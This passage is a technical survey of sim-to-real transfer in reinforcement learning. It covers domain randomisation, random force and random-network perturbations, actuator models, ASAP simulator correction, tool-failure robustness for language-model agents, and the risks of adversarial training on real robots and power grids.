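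Suppose the designer changes the parameters from their nominal values to $\xi$. Each term then changes by some amount. Let a bar mark the nominal value of a term and a tilde mark the change. The motors may also deliver less than the commanded torque $\tau_{\text{command}}$, and $\tilde\tau_{\text{motor}}$ is the part they lose. Moving all the changes to the right-hand side gives

$$\bar M\ddot q+\bar C+\bar G+\bar\tau_{\text{contact}}=\tau_{\text{command}}+\tau_\xi$$

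$$\tau_\xi=-\left(\tilde M\ddot q+\tilde C+\tilde G+\tilde\tau_{\text{contact}}+\tilde\tau_{\text{motor}}\right)$$

The left-hand side describes the nominal robot, so a simulator with changed parameters moves exactly like the nominal simulator with an extra torque $\tau_\xi$. For the earlier cart with missing mass, the extra term is the backward force an adversary would have to apply.

The real robot also differs from the nominal one by some extra torque, $\tau_{\text{real}}$, which varies with the robot's state. Randomisation includes the real robot among its training environments only if

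$$\tau_{\text{real}}\in\{\tau_\xi:\xi\in\Xi\}$$

where $\Xi$ contains all the parameter values that the simulator allows. Widening the ranges adds more torques of the same form, but none of a new form.

A springy joint shows the difference. Suppose the real joint pulls back towards its resting angle, and the simulator has no parameter for this. Extra damping adds a torque proportional to the joint's speed, and extra inertia adds one proportional to its acceleration. When the joint is still but away from its resting angle, both of these torques are zero, while the spring still pulls. During a steady swing, acceleration is proportional to the angle, so reducing the limb's inertia can have the same effect as the spring. But a swing at twice the frequency needs only a quarter of the reduction, so no single inertia value works for both swings.

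Cha and colleagues give two reasons why the torques a simulator can produce are limited. First, simulators often do not allow some parameters, such as the softness of contacts, to be changed once training has started. Second, the equations leave out some physical effects. Simple motor models, for example, omit friction that drops once a joint starts to move, magnetic forces that vary with the motor's position, and the way a gear's response depends on its earlier movement.

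They overstate the condition by presenting it as a requirement for successful transfer, since a policy can cope with an error that was missing from its training. The condition determines whether the policy has trained with the real error, and their own experiments include a successful transfer without such training.

### Random forces and random networks

If every parameter change amounts to an extra torque, a designer can add torques directly instead of varying the parameters. Random force injection does this by adding random offsets and noise to the motor torques during simulation. According to Cha and colleagues, policies trained this way transfer about as well as those trained with domain randomisation, and the method needs less tuning. But the injected torques do not depend on the robot's motion, unlike the torque from a spring, which increases as the joint bends.

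Cha and colleagues therefore generate the torques with a small, untrained neural network that receives the robot's state. The algorithm draws the network's weights at random at the start of each rollout and keeps them until the end, so each rollout has its own consistent, arbitrary error in the physics. The perturbations respond to the state, as an adversary's forces do, but they come from a random draw that stays fixed for the rollout, like a randomised friction value.

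The network can add up to 50 N·m at each joint and 80 N at the torso. It has no constant terms, so it adds nothing when all its inputs are zero, because Cha and colleagues assume the simulator is most accurate when the robot is at rest in its default pose and touching nothing. Half of the simulated copies receive no perturbation, which they found necessary for learning a proper gait. The policy also trains with random delays of up to 10 milliseconds, so the network does not replace every varied parameter.

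They tested the method on TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 m tall that weighs about 100 kg. Its motors drive the joints through 100:1 gears, which makes the real torques hard to predict. The domain randomisation baseline varied friction and the masses of body parts from 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal. It also varied centres of mass, motor strength, damping, sensor noise, pushes and delays. In one test, they moved the policies to a different simulator and added a spring of stiffness 250 N·m per radian to every joint. The command was to walk forwards at 0.8 m/s, and the table gives the average speed.

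| Training | Normal joints | Highest damping and friction in the joints | Springs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.42 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
| Random force injection | 0.72 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Random networks | 0.83 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

None of the policies had trained with springs. Two of the three randomised policies collapsed, and the third stayed upright but did not move forward. The policies trained with random networks moved at a little under half the commanded speed. The torque from a spring this stiff exceeds the 50 N·m limit once a joint bends more than 11 degrees, so even the networks covered only part of the error.

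In another test with soft ground, rough terrain and altered feet, all three randomised policies fell within six seconds. Two of the three policies trained with random force injection fell within a minute, while all three trained with random networks kept walking.

These results support the method more clearly than they support the explanation. The randomised policies reached only about half the commanded speed even with normal joints. In a third test, Cha and colleagues used the same parameter ranges in which those policies had trained, so the policies' training simulator could produce every error in the test. The randomised policies completed 94.1 per cent of the 20-second walks, against 99.7 per cent for policies trained with random networks. Missing torques cannot explain this difference. The randomised policies may have learned a worse gait, perhaps because they had no unperturbed copies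 to practise in.

On the laboratory's uneven, slippery floor, policies from all three methods transferred to the real robot without further training and followed commands about equally well, though those trained with domain randomisation turned most accurately. Cha and colleagues then had the robot walk at 0.4 m/s across a soft gym mat 6 cm thick. Every policy trained with domain randomisation fell. Some of those trained with random force injection crossed, while others fell or veered off course. All those trained with random networks crossed.

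The strict condition would rule out the success in the laboratory, because the baseline's parameters could not have reproduced the behaviour of the real gears exactly. The mat fits the argument better, because it is soft and none of the baseline's ranges covered soft ground.

Random networks don't need a simulator with changeable parameters, and they restrict the form of the error less. They still need a simulator of this particular robot that can run hundreds of millions of steps. The designer must also choose the 50 N·m and 80 N limits.

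### Is randomisation necessary, and is it enough?

Eight years earlier, Tan and colleagues had observed that varied parameters and random pushes had similar effects on their policies, and noted that uncertain parameters act like extra forces and torques. Their robot, the Minitaur, has four legs and eight motors. It fell immediately when they ran a policy trained in the standard simulator on it.

They then compared three ways of training it to trot. For each, they trained 100 controllers and ran the three with the best simulated returns three times each on the robot. Controllers trained in the standard simulator, with or without random pushes of 130 to 220 N, did badly on the robot. Only those trained with pushes in an improved simulator performed about as well on the robot as in simulation.

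The team improved the simulator by adding delay and replacing its motor model. In the standard simulator, motor commands took effect and sensors reported the result immediately, whereas the real policy worked with a delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds. The first replacement motor model assumed that torque rises in proportion to electric current, and the real robot often sank to the ground under controllers that worked in simulation. Real motors produce less and less additional torque as the current grows. Varying motor strength by 20 per cent changes the slope of the linear model but keeps it linear, so the team measured the real curve and put it into the simulator. Without either the motor model or the delay, the controllers did not work on the robot.

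Randomisation still helped after the simulator was improved. With varied parameters, random pushes and a short list of sensor readings, all nine runs on the robot covered more than 3 m without a fall. The average return across the simulated test environments fell, but returns also varied less between them. Tan and colleagues based the ranges on their measurements plus small margins, and recommend randomisation only where necessary.

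Some motors are too complicated to model with a formula. Hwangbo and colleagues, in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), recorded commands and the resulting torques on ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, and trained a neural network to predict the torques from the commands. This "actuator net" simulated each of the 12 joint motors in an otherwise ordinary simulator. With policies trained there, ANYmal ran 25 per cent faster than its previous record and got back on its feet after a fall. Such networks remain useful. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports varying friction, body mass and other quantities by 5 to 20 per cent for a Unitree Go1, a small commercial four-legged robot. Policies still had significant trouble on the real robot before the team added an actuator net.

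These cases show that randomisation is sometimes not enough, but Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) argue in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* that it is sometimes unnecessary. They trained the Laikago, another four-legged robot, to trot and pace in a single unmodified environment, and the policies worked on the real robot without adaptation. Using the trotting policy, the robot carried 10 kg of bricks, tolerated 16 milliseconds of added delay and walked up a 4-degree slope, although the policy had not been trained under any of these conditions.

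Earlier work by another team had failed to transfer similar gaits to the same type of robot without adaptation, so Xie and colleagues looked for what differed in their own approach. In separate tests, they withheld the body's velocity from the policy and made the motors four times stiffer, so that the motors forced each joint towards its target angle even when a foot touched the ground at an unexpected moment. With either change, the policies failed on the robot, and randomising mass, inertia, motor stiffness and delay did not fix the problem.

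Randomisation even reduced robustness to some of the parameters it varied. In simulation, pacing policies without velocity readings could carry about 18 kg of extra mass after training in one environment, but about 9 kg after training with varied parameters. The original design worked with or without randomisation, but randomisation lowered its top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s.

Delay was the exception, because policies trained without variation failed once it exceeded 17 milliseconds. A policy trained with only the delay varied, up to 20 milliseconds, coped with a delay of 32 milliseconds both in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues conclude that designers should first test in simulation which errors the policy cannot tolerate, and then randomise only those.

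The two studies of four-legged robots are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. The Laikago's real delay was under 4 milliseconds, and a policy trained without randomisation could tolerate more than four times as much. The Minitaur's delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds would have been close to the limit even for the Laikago's policies. Whether randomisation is needed depends on how large the simulator's remaining error is compared with the error that a policy trained without it can tolerate. This may be why Peng and colleagues, who barely calibrated their simulated arm, needed randomisation.

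Xie and colleagues' evidence also covers a narrow set of tasks. For safety, they ran the full set of real-robot tests on only one policy per gait. The policies followed a reference gait at moderate speed, and the team expected a larger reality gap for running and jumping. Their advice against varying the robot's own parameters does not extend to unknown surroundings. They accept that a policy with memory needs varied terrain in training to learn to adapt.

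### Correcting the simulator with real data

Jumping and kicking were the targets of Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, who corrected the simulator with recordings from the robot. Like the methods that fit parameter ranges to data, ASAP starts from real motion, but it does not limit the correction to listed parameters. It has four steps:

1. Train policies in simulation to imitate human movements from video, and run them on the real robot while cameras and sensors record its motion.
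2. Start the simulated robot in a recorded state and repeat the recorded action. The simulated robot usually ends up somewhere else.
3. Train a second policy to adjust the action so that the simulated robot reaches the recorded next state, with a penalty for large adjustments.
4. Build this adjustment into the simulator, continue training the original policy there, and return it to the robot without the adjustment.

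If $f_{\text{sim}}(s,a)$ is the simulator's next state and $\Delta(s,a)$ is the learned adjustment, the corrected simulator is

$$f_{\text{corrected}}(s,a)=f_{\text{sim}}\bigl(s,\,a+\Delta(s,a)\bigr)$$

Suppose the real motors are too weak for a jump that succeeds in simulation. The adjustment then learns to weaken the leg commands, the simulated robot also fails to jump, and the policy has to learn a movement that works with weak motors. ASAP estimates the one error that the real robot has, whereas Cha and colleagues train against many random ones.

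Gao and colleagues first tested this between simulators, with one standing in for reality. They replayed one second of recorded motion and measured how far the body parts ended up from their recorded positions. The average error was 80.8 mm without correction and 77.6 mm after fitting the robot's mass, centre of mass and motor gains. It was 68.1 mm with a network that predicted the error in the next state, and 37.9 mm with ASAP. The small gain from fitting parameters is consistent with the torque argument when the simulators differ in their equations as well as their settings.

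The work on the real robot, a 1.35 m Unitree G1 humanoid, was harder. A correction for all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded clips, but the motions overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. Gao and colleagues settled for 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints, where the simulator modelled the mechanism badly. Further training in the corrected simulator reduced the average position error from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick and from 159 to 112 mm for a basketball player's celebration, which was not in the recordings. These improvements are useful, but the comparison covers only two motions and one alternative, the original policy.

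Methods that use real data also have limits. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) points out that ASAP depends on data from the particular hardware, so another robot needs new recordings. *FADA* (2026) notes that any such method can correct only what its parameters or correction model can represent. ASAP applies its correction through the motor commands, so it cannot add a force on the torso that no motor could produce.

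Replacing the physics altogether with a learned model avoids this restriction, but training could then reward behaviour that does not work. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) shows a network predicting stable walking for a policy that fell badly in the simulator the network was meant to imitate.

### Where good simulators are slow or missing

Walking robots are relatively easy to simulate because they consist of rigid bodies in contact with firm ground. Touch is harder to simulate. He and Xu explain that contact forces at a fingertip are stiff, change very quickly and depend on surface details too fine for standard robot description files. They also require very short time steps, which slow the simulation down. He and Xu expect randomisation to work less reliably for touch than for vision, but they know of no controlled study of this.

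Outside robotics, there may be no suitable simulator. In a language-model agent, a language model carries out a task by calling software tools, such as a search service or a booking system, and the tool's response serves as the next state. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used about 4,000 stored examples as training data to prepare a small language model for tools that fail.

Each stored example contains a user's request, a list of tools and the correct call. Zhou and colleagues used 16 kinds of edit to these examples as a form of domain randomisation, such as adding typing errors, duplicate tools or misleading descriptions. Stored examples cannot reproduce a time-out, because it occurs in response to a call the model has just made. Training on such failures would have required an environment that ran the tools and produced their errors while the model acted. Zhou and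 colleagues instead simulated these failures only in the test, using software that intercepted the model's first call, returned one of six errors and scored the model's next attempt.

| Model | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy after a tool error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on tool use | 61% | 37% |
| Trained on unedited examples | 64% | 32% |
| Trained on edited examples | 64% | 41% |

Tool errors reduced accuracy by 23.1 percentage points after training on the edited examples, compared with 31.5 after training on unedited ones. Zhou and colleagues describe this as closing 27 per cent of the gap and attribute it to greater persistence, as the model gave up less often after an error. However, training on unedited examples had made the model worse at recovering from errors, so part of the gain only reverses that damage. Accuracy after an error was about four points higher than the original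 model's.

The test is also a rough simulator. A model earns full credit for calling the correct tool again, even after a message that access was refused. With a real service, the same call would probably keep failing until someone supplied new credentials.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose treating such failures as a reality gap throughout the field. They treat clean benchmarks, in which tools always respond promptly and correctly, as the simulator. They suggest adding random time-outs, partial failures and incomplete responses to these training environments, and making the failures more frequent as training proceeds. They also suggest learning a correction that makes simulated tool responses realistic, much as ASAP corrects a physics simulator.

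The proposal is a research agenda and does not test these ideas. Its main example concerns observations rather than dynamics. When the request was in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent, often because the model copied Chinese words into fields where the tool expected English.

Simulated failures that consist of a short error message are easy to add, but somebody has to think of them first. None of the six errors that Zhou and colleagues used covers a tool that returns a correctly formatted answer from last year's data.

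## Adversarial interventions on real systems

Where no adequate simulator exists, a policy has to do at least part of its learning on the real system. Randomising parameters there is rarely practical, since designers cannot change a robot's limbs and motors before every rollout. An adversary only has to apply a force or alter a command, which is as easy on a real robot as on a simulated one, but it can cause damage. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and Queeney and colleagues both object to "potentially dangerous adversarial interventions" where training needs real-world data.

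### Why the danger follows from the method

The adversary gains whatever the protagonist loses. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step for up to 1,000 steps, and nothing after a fall. An adversary that slows the robot by a tenth gains about 100 points, while one that topples it at step 20 gains 980. A fall is therefore among the adversary's best results, and it earns the same reward whether the robot sinks to its knees or snaps a leg. A safety cost can make the incentive even more direct. In their simulated comparison, Queeney and colleagues trained the adversary to maximise that cost, so it was rewarded for unsafe events.

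Ordinary trial and error also makes robots fall, but usually less often as the policy improves. An adversary improves over the same period and learns to find the weaknesses that remain. It also acts from the start, when the protagonist can barely stand. Training the protagonist in a rough simulator first helps with this, although the protagonist will be weaker on the real robot than in simulation because of the reality gap.

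A fall in simulation only requires a reset, but on hardware somebody has to pick the robot up, and it may have broken a joint or hit a bystander. Unnoticed damage also affects the data, because a robot with a bent leg has different dynamics from the one that began training.

Queeney and colleagues trained for a million steps, in rollouts of 1,000 steps, with an adversary whose action replaced the protagonist's on 10 per cent of steps, or 5 per cent in a milder version. The adversary therefore took about 100 hostile actions per rollout and 100,000 over the whole of training, or half as many in the milder version.

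| Share of hostile steps | In one rollout | In a million steps | Three in a row, in a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 50,000 | 125 |
| 10% | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

At 20 steps per second, a million steps take about 14 hours. An adversary that acts at 5 per cent of those steps would take about 50,000 hostile actions, or one per second on average. If only one in 10,000 of these actions caused damage, the robot would still need about five repairs. Doubling the adversary's share of steps doubles the number of hostile actions but multiplies the runs of three in a row by eight, and the robot has no chance to correct itself during such a run. An adversary that pushes at every step, as in the original version of robust adversarial reinforcement learning, would act a million times.

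Random shoves at the same rate would do less harm, because most come at a harmless moment or from a harmless direction, whereas an adversary learns when to shove and from which direction.

### Why a small force limit is not enough

A designer might hope that weak pushes can do only a little harm. This is true of a box on a table, which stops moving soon after the push ends. A standing robot is different because once it leans, gravity makes it lean further. In simplified form,

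$$x_{t+1}=1.1\,x_t+u_t+w_t$$

where $x$ is the lean in degrees, $u$ is the policy's correction and $w$ is the adversary's push. If an untrained policy makes no useful correction, a single push of 0.1 degrees grows to more than 10 degrees within 49 steps. Halving the push delays this by only seven steps, and no limit above zero prevents the fall.

A trained policy can keep the lean small, but the robot's motors have limits too. If they can correct at most 0.5 degrees per step, the robot cannot recover from a lean of more than 5 degrees, because the lean then grows faster than the motors can reduce it. An adversary that adds 0.1 degrees per step lowers this threshold to 4 degrees. Limiting the adversary's force therefore protects the robot only if the policy already keeps the lean well below the threshold, which is what the training is supposed to teach.

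The push also supplies hardly any of the energy that does the damage. A force of 10 N over 1 cm contributes 0.1 joules, whereas gravity contributes about 340 joules if a 50 kg robot then falls and its centre of mass drops 0.7 m.

### Cutting lines on a power grid

Power grids have a similar instability. Suppose three identical lines carry 100 megawatts each to a city, and each can carry 140. If an adversary disconnects one, the other two have to carry 150 each. They overload and disconnect automatically, and the city loses all 300 megawatts. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), overloaded transformers can explode, and an overloaded line heats up and sags, so the current may jump to the ground and endanger people. A sagging line of this kind caused the North American blackout of 2003.

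*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 round of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in which policies operate a simulated grid. Every five minutes of simulated time, a policy could change the connections between lines or the output of power stations. A rollout lasted a week but ended early if any customer lost supply. In one of the two tracks, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines.

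This opponent followed a fixed random rule instead of learning. According to *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020), it cut one line per day, at a random time, and kept it out of service for four hours. It chose among ten lines that also underwent maintenance, and favoured those carrying more current than usual. Omnes and colleagues considered a trained opponent but did not try one, because it would have needed reliable and varied policies to train against. They restricted the opponent because one that could cut a line at every step would probably have made the task impossible. The organisers kept an opponent in 2021, and *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) warns that an overly aggressive one would turn the competition into an unrealistic game.

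One cut per day from this opponent is far milder than interference on 5 per cent of steps, but it still adds up to about 36,500 deliberate disconnections per century. Competitors received hundreds of years of simulated supply and demand to train on.

Training with the opponent seems to have helped. Omnes and colleagues compared three leading policies from this track with a leading policy from an earlier competition that had no opponent. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and completing every week scores at least 80, the three scored between 64 and 74 without the opponent and between 45 and 61 with it. The earlier policy dropped from 58 to 19. Omnes and colleagues caution that one such policy is not enough for a firm conclusion.

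In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary on simulated power grids and rewarded it for the operating policy's losses. They allowed it only one attack every few steps, partly to avoid constant blackouts during training. Even random disconnections reduced one competition-winning policy's average time before a blackout from 738 steps to 55 on the larger of two grids. The learned attacks reduced the performance of winning policies by more than 90 per cent. To train a policy to withstand the attacks, they kept the adversary fixed and started from an already trained policy, because learning from scratch under attack was difficult.

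No grid operator could allow this kind of training on a live network. Operators take lines out of service for maintenance, but they plan the work in advance, whereas the opponent disconnects lines without warning and favours heavily loaded ones. Industry rules require the grid to keep working after the loss of any single line or power station. According to Omnes and colleagues, operators check this with forecasts and simulated disconnections.

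### Robots and people as adversaries

Learned adversaries have nevertheless worked on real robots. Pinto, Davidson and Gupta tested the idea on a two-armed Baxter robot in *Supervision via Competition* (2016), a year before they co-wrote the paper on robust adversarial reinforcement learning. A grasping network used one arm to pick up objects from a table. After each successful grasp, a second network chose an attack, either shaking the arm that held the object or using the other arm to snatch it away. Both networks learned from the outcome, so the grasping network came to select grips that survived an attack.

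Several features of the design limited the possible harm. The grasping network had already learned from 40,000 attempts. The adversary could choose only from 15 shakes, all of the same speed and size, or 36 ways of snatching. It acted once per grasp, so it could not build up a series of pushes. A successful attack usually only made the robot drop the object. The researchers reduced the grip from 35 N to 7 N during these trials to give the adversary a better chance, and this also made the tugging gentler.

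The robot attempted about 11,000 grasps in this phase. The adversary attacked about 3,100 of the successful grasps and dislodged the object in about 700 cases. In the final test, the robot tried to lift each of ten unfamiliar objects ten times. At full grip strength, it succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts, compared with 68 per cent for a network trained without an adversary on slightly more data. At the reduced strength, the figures were 65 and 47 per cent. Overall, the learned adversary was clearly useful on hardware, although with one hand tool at full strength the robot managed only six lifts out of ten, compared with all ten for the network trained without an adversary. The number of attacks was modest, since an adversary that acted on 5 per cent of steps would make more than 3,100 within 63 rollouts of 1,000 steps.

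Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, replaced the second arm with people, but only in simulation. Each of 25 participants spent about ten minutes at a keyboard, trying to pull an object from a simulated Baxter's grip with a force of fixed strength in one of six directions. The table shows success rates averaged over the study's five objects.

| Training | Successful grasps | Still held after a random pull |
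|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47% | 26% |
| Learned adversary | 59% | 47% |
| Human adversary | 67% | 47% |

Duan and colleagues expected people to do better than the learned adversary because people understand how objects behave, but found no significant difference. For some grasps, a pull in almost any direction worked, so skill hardly mattered. Some participants were also not very hostile, and one stopped using the pulls that were hardest for the robot. A person who holds back like this would be safer near a real robot than a learned adversary, but less useful for finding the robot's weaknesses.

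### An arm that protects and perturbs

In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a real humanoid, ToddlerBot, which is 0.56 m tall and weighs 3.4 kg. Because the robot can fall, four elastic ropes connected its shoulders to a robot arm with a force sensor. While the humanoid practised walking on a treadmill, the arm followed its horizontal movements and helped keep it upright. If the torso tilted too far or the sensor registered a strong sideways pull, the arm lifted the robot and the trial restarted. With this protection, 20 minutes of real training doubled the walking speed of the policy learned in simulation.

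The arm deliberately perturbed the humanoid only in a different task, in which the robot hung from the ropes and had to learn to swing as high as possible by moving its legs. Hu and colleagues trained it entirely on hardware because the ropes are hard to simulate. In some periods, the arm moved by up to 5 cm in time with the swing to amplify it, and in others it moved against the swing to damp it. Over three training runs per condition, the robot learned faster with a perturbing arm than with a stationary one, and performed best with a helping arm.

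The arm followed a formula, so it was not a learned adversary and could not discover more harmful movements. The robot hung from ropes and could not fall over, and the experiment measured the size of the swing, not whether the policy could withstand disturbances. It does show that people can perturb a real robot safely and usefully when they choose the disturbance and support the robot throughout.

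The arm's support can itself distort training. A stationary arm often dragged the humanoid backwards during walking practice and hindered learning. When the arm held the robot slightly too high throughout, the policy learned quickly but came to depend on the support, and its performance collapsed once the arm was 2 cm lower. Hu and colleagues therefore lowered the arm gradually during training.

Their equipment could not carry a full-sized humanoid, so they suggest an industrial arm or a bridge crane with force sensing for larger robots. TOCABI, the 1.8 m humanoid in Cha and colleagues' experiments, is about 29 times as heavy as ToddlerBot and three times as tall, so a comparable fall would release almost 100 times as much energy.

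### An adversary that adjusts its own strength

In *LiRA*, Kobayashi (2024) trained a four-legged robot against a learned adversary using only real-world data. During training, the adversary supplied imaginary horizontal forces to the robot's controller, which moved the legs as if somebody had shoved the body, though nothing physically pushed it. These leg movements could still tip the robot over, and during debugging an excessive imaginary force did so and damaged the frame.

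Kobayashi's method limits such forces with the help of a learned model of the robot's dynamics. The adversary earns its reward by making the next state hard to predict. For each recorded step, the method compares two predictions, one that takes the disturbance $d$ into account and one that does not:

$$\log p(s'\mid s,a,d)-\log p(s'\mid s,a)\le\rho$$

If the difference exceeds the tolerance $\rho$, the disturbances are affecting the robot more than the designer wants, and the method pulls the adversary back towards weak random noise. If it is below $\rho$, the adversary may become stronger. Kobayashi set $\rho$ to 1.5, so knowing the disturbance may make the observed next state at most about 4.5 times as probable. The limit applies to prediction rather than falls, but a robot losing its balance is hard to predict, so the adversary tends to weaken in such states.

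During the first 40 minutes of robot time, the disturbances stayed close to the weak noise, and they grew only once the model predicted well. After 40 minutes, the robot still resisted a large imaginary force and lost its balance. After 80 minutes, or 96,000 steps, it walked in the direction of the force and stayed upright. This is a rare example of a learned adversary improving a walking policy on a real robot.

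Kobayashi then extended training to 120 minutes. The disturbances became more aggressive, the robot fell more often, and the automatic adjustment reacted too slowly to restore the balance. He suspects that the growing store of ordinary data left too few bad cases in each update. A limit that depends on learning can fail after working for more than an hour, which is a good reason to also keep a fixed force limit and a person at the stop button.

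### Push tests are not adversarial training

At the end of the experiment, a person pulled the four-legged robot in four directions, and it walked with each pull. Such tests are common. Zhao and colleagues, for example, threw boxes at their wheeled robot and kicked it. These tests are much less risky than adversarial training because the policy has finished learning and is fairly competent, and the tester chooses the strength of each push and can wait or stop if the robot staggers. A learned adversary would exploit the stagger because it is rewarded for making the robot fail.

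Push tests provide limited evidence. If a robot withstands 40 pushes without a fall, its true rate of falling could still be as high as 7 per cent. Testers also tend to choose obvious pushes, and may never find the moment in the robot's stride when a light tap would knock it over. A learned adversary could search for that moment, but it would need many trials and probably many falls.

### Moving the adversary into a model

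The simplest way to protect the hardware is to keep the adversary in a simulator and put only the finished policy on the robot. Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, do this with policies that consist of program code written by a language model. A second language model, called Alice, reads the code and changes the simulated scene to make it fail, for example by moving an object during the task. Alice does not earn its score from failure alone. If $s_0$ is the policy's success rate on a changed scene before further refinement and $s_{\text{end}}$ is the rate two rounds later, the score is

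$$(1-s_0)\,\max(0,\,s_{\text{end}}-s_0)$$

A scene on which success rises from 20 to 70 per cent scores 0.4, and an impossible scene scores zero. In simulated tests with changed scenes, the approach raised success rates by 14 to 20 per cent. On a real robot arm, the finished programs succeeded in 92.5 per cent of trials on four new tasks, although that result mainly reflects a cooperative role in which Alice proposes related tasks. The approach still needs a simulator that can represent the relevant changes.

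Where there is no simulator, a neural network can learn the dynamics from ordinary rollouts, and the adversary can act inside that network. Kobayashi's method does not do this, since it uses its learned model only to regulate an adversary that acts on the robot. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do confine the adversary to a learned model. They also leave the original training unchanged and add the adversary only when the policy is in use. At each step, their method works as follows:

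1. Start from the current state and consider many possible sequences of actions, using the trained policy's choices as a first guess.
2. Predict the result of each action with the learned model.
3. Shift each predicted state by a small amount $\delta$, in the direction that most reduces its estimated value: $\min_{\|\delta\|\le R}V(\hat s'+\delta)$.
4. Continue from the shifted state, and stop looking ahead where several separately trained models disagree too much.
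5. Choose the action that does best under these pessimistic predictions, carry it out, and start again from the next real state.

No hostile action reaches the environment. The designer can also choose the radius $R$ after training, when they may know more about where the system will operate.

Herremans and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, a robot arm reaching for a target and the one-legged hopper, with five training runs each. When they changed the arm's damping and gearing or the hopper's mass and friction, performance dropped less than with the original policy. The pessimistic shifts often produced the whole gain, although on the arm, planning without them also helped considerably.

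The tests did not use real hardware, where the method's speed could be a problem. Each decision for the hopper took at least 0.09 seconds, even with half the lookahead used in the main tests. That allows at most about 11 decisions per second, whereas Kobayashi's robot needed 20.

The remaining risk comes from errors in the learned model. The planner looks for actions with good predicted results, and some results look good only because the model is wrong. When Herremans and colleagues removed the check for disagreement between models on the reaching task, performance fell below that of the original policy. Errors also accumulate over long predictions. If each step enlarges an error by 10 per cent, an initial error of 0.1 mm grows to 4.5 mm after 40 steps and to 79 mm after 70. On the hopper, Herremans and colleagues found that prediction errors grew sharply beyond 70 steps, so they limited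 predictions to 40 steps.

The models can agree and still be wrong, because they all learn from the same rollouts. If the robot has only walked on a dry floor, every model may predict a firm grip on a wet one, and the check will not stop the planner from choosing a long stride. The adversary can shift the predicted state a little, but a real slip may be far larger than $R$. Since this method plans while the robot is working, the robot carries out the mistaken action immediately.

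## Perturbing recorded data instead of the environment

Herremans and colleagues confine their adversary to a learned model of the dynamics. Two other methods use no such model and alter recorded data instead. The policy collects ordinary rollouts in one environment, and the training algorithm changes the recorded next states when it calculates value targets.

Suppose a robot's tilt rises from 2 to 3 degrees during a step that earns a reward of 1. If a tilt of 3 degrees has a value of 50 and the discount factor is 0.9, the ordinary target is 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46. The algorithm may instead compute the target as if the robot had reached 3.2 degrees, where the value is only 46, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 46 = 42.4. The altered step is called a virtual transition, meaning a recorded transition that is changed only in the computation, to imitate different dynamics.

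Mankowitz and colleagues' method and RAPO also use altered next states in their targets, but they need a simulator to compute those states under changed parameters. Here the alteration is simple arithmetic on stored numbers, so the data could come from a real machine.

### Random scaling and a pessimistic average

In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman represent the unknown dynamics by a distribution over transition models, as domain randomisation does. But they produce the models by scaling recorded changes. Their method, risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU), repeats five steps:

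1. Run the current policy in the nominal environment and store every transition.
2. Take a batch of stored transitions. For each one, create five virtual next states by stretching or shrinking the recorded change in every coordinate: $\tilde s'_i=s_i+(1+x_i)(s'_i-s_i)$, with each $x_i$ drawn at random between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. Calculate a reward target for each virtual next state, sort the five targets from worst to best, and combine them in a weighted average that favours the worst.
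4. Do the same for the safety cost, putting the highest costs first.
5. Train the reward and cost value networks towards these averages, then update the policy.

If the tilt rises from 2 to 3 degrees, the virtual tilts lie between 2.8 and 3.2 degrees. The weights come from the Wang transform, a formula from insurance pricing:

$$w_i=g\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)-g\left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right),\qquad g(u)=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(u)+0.75\right)$$

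Here $n$ is the number of samples and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If 0 replaced the 0.75, all five weights would be equal. With 0.75, they are as follows:

| | Worst | Second | Third | Fourth | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example target | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Weight | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The weighted average is 4.5, compared with an ordinary mean of 6.4. If the same five numbers were costs, the order would reverse and the weighted average would be 8.1.

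Five samples rarely include the most extreme scalings. If the possible targets are spread evenly over a range, five samples lower the average by just under four fifths as much as unlimited samples would. Queeney and Benosman saw no meaningful improvement from using more than five.

They also prove that applying the pessimistic average at every step gives the same objective as a worst case in which an opponent reweights the distribution of transition models, separately for each state and action. The policy maximises its expected return under the worst permitted reweighting, and must stay within its safety budget under the worst reweighting for costs. The Wang transform limits how much the opponent can reweight the models. For example, the worst tenth can receive at most about 30 per cent of the weight. The training algorithm finds the opponent's choice by sorting the targets, so it doesn't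 need to run a search.

The opponent can only reweight models that the random scaling produces, so the guarantee still depends on the distribution the designer chose. The opponent makes a new choice at each state and action, so it is rectangular, like the one in the robust Bellman equation.

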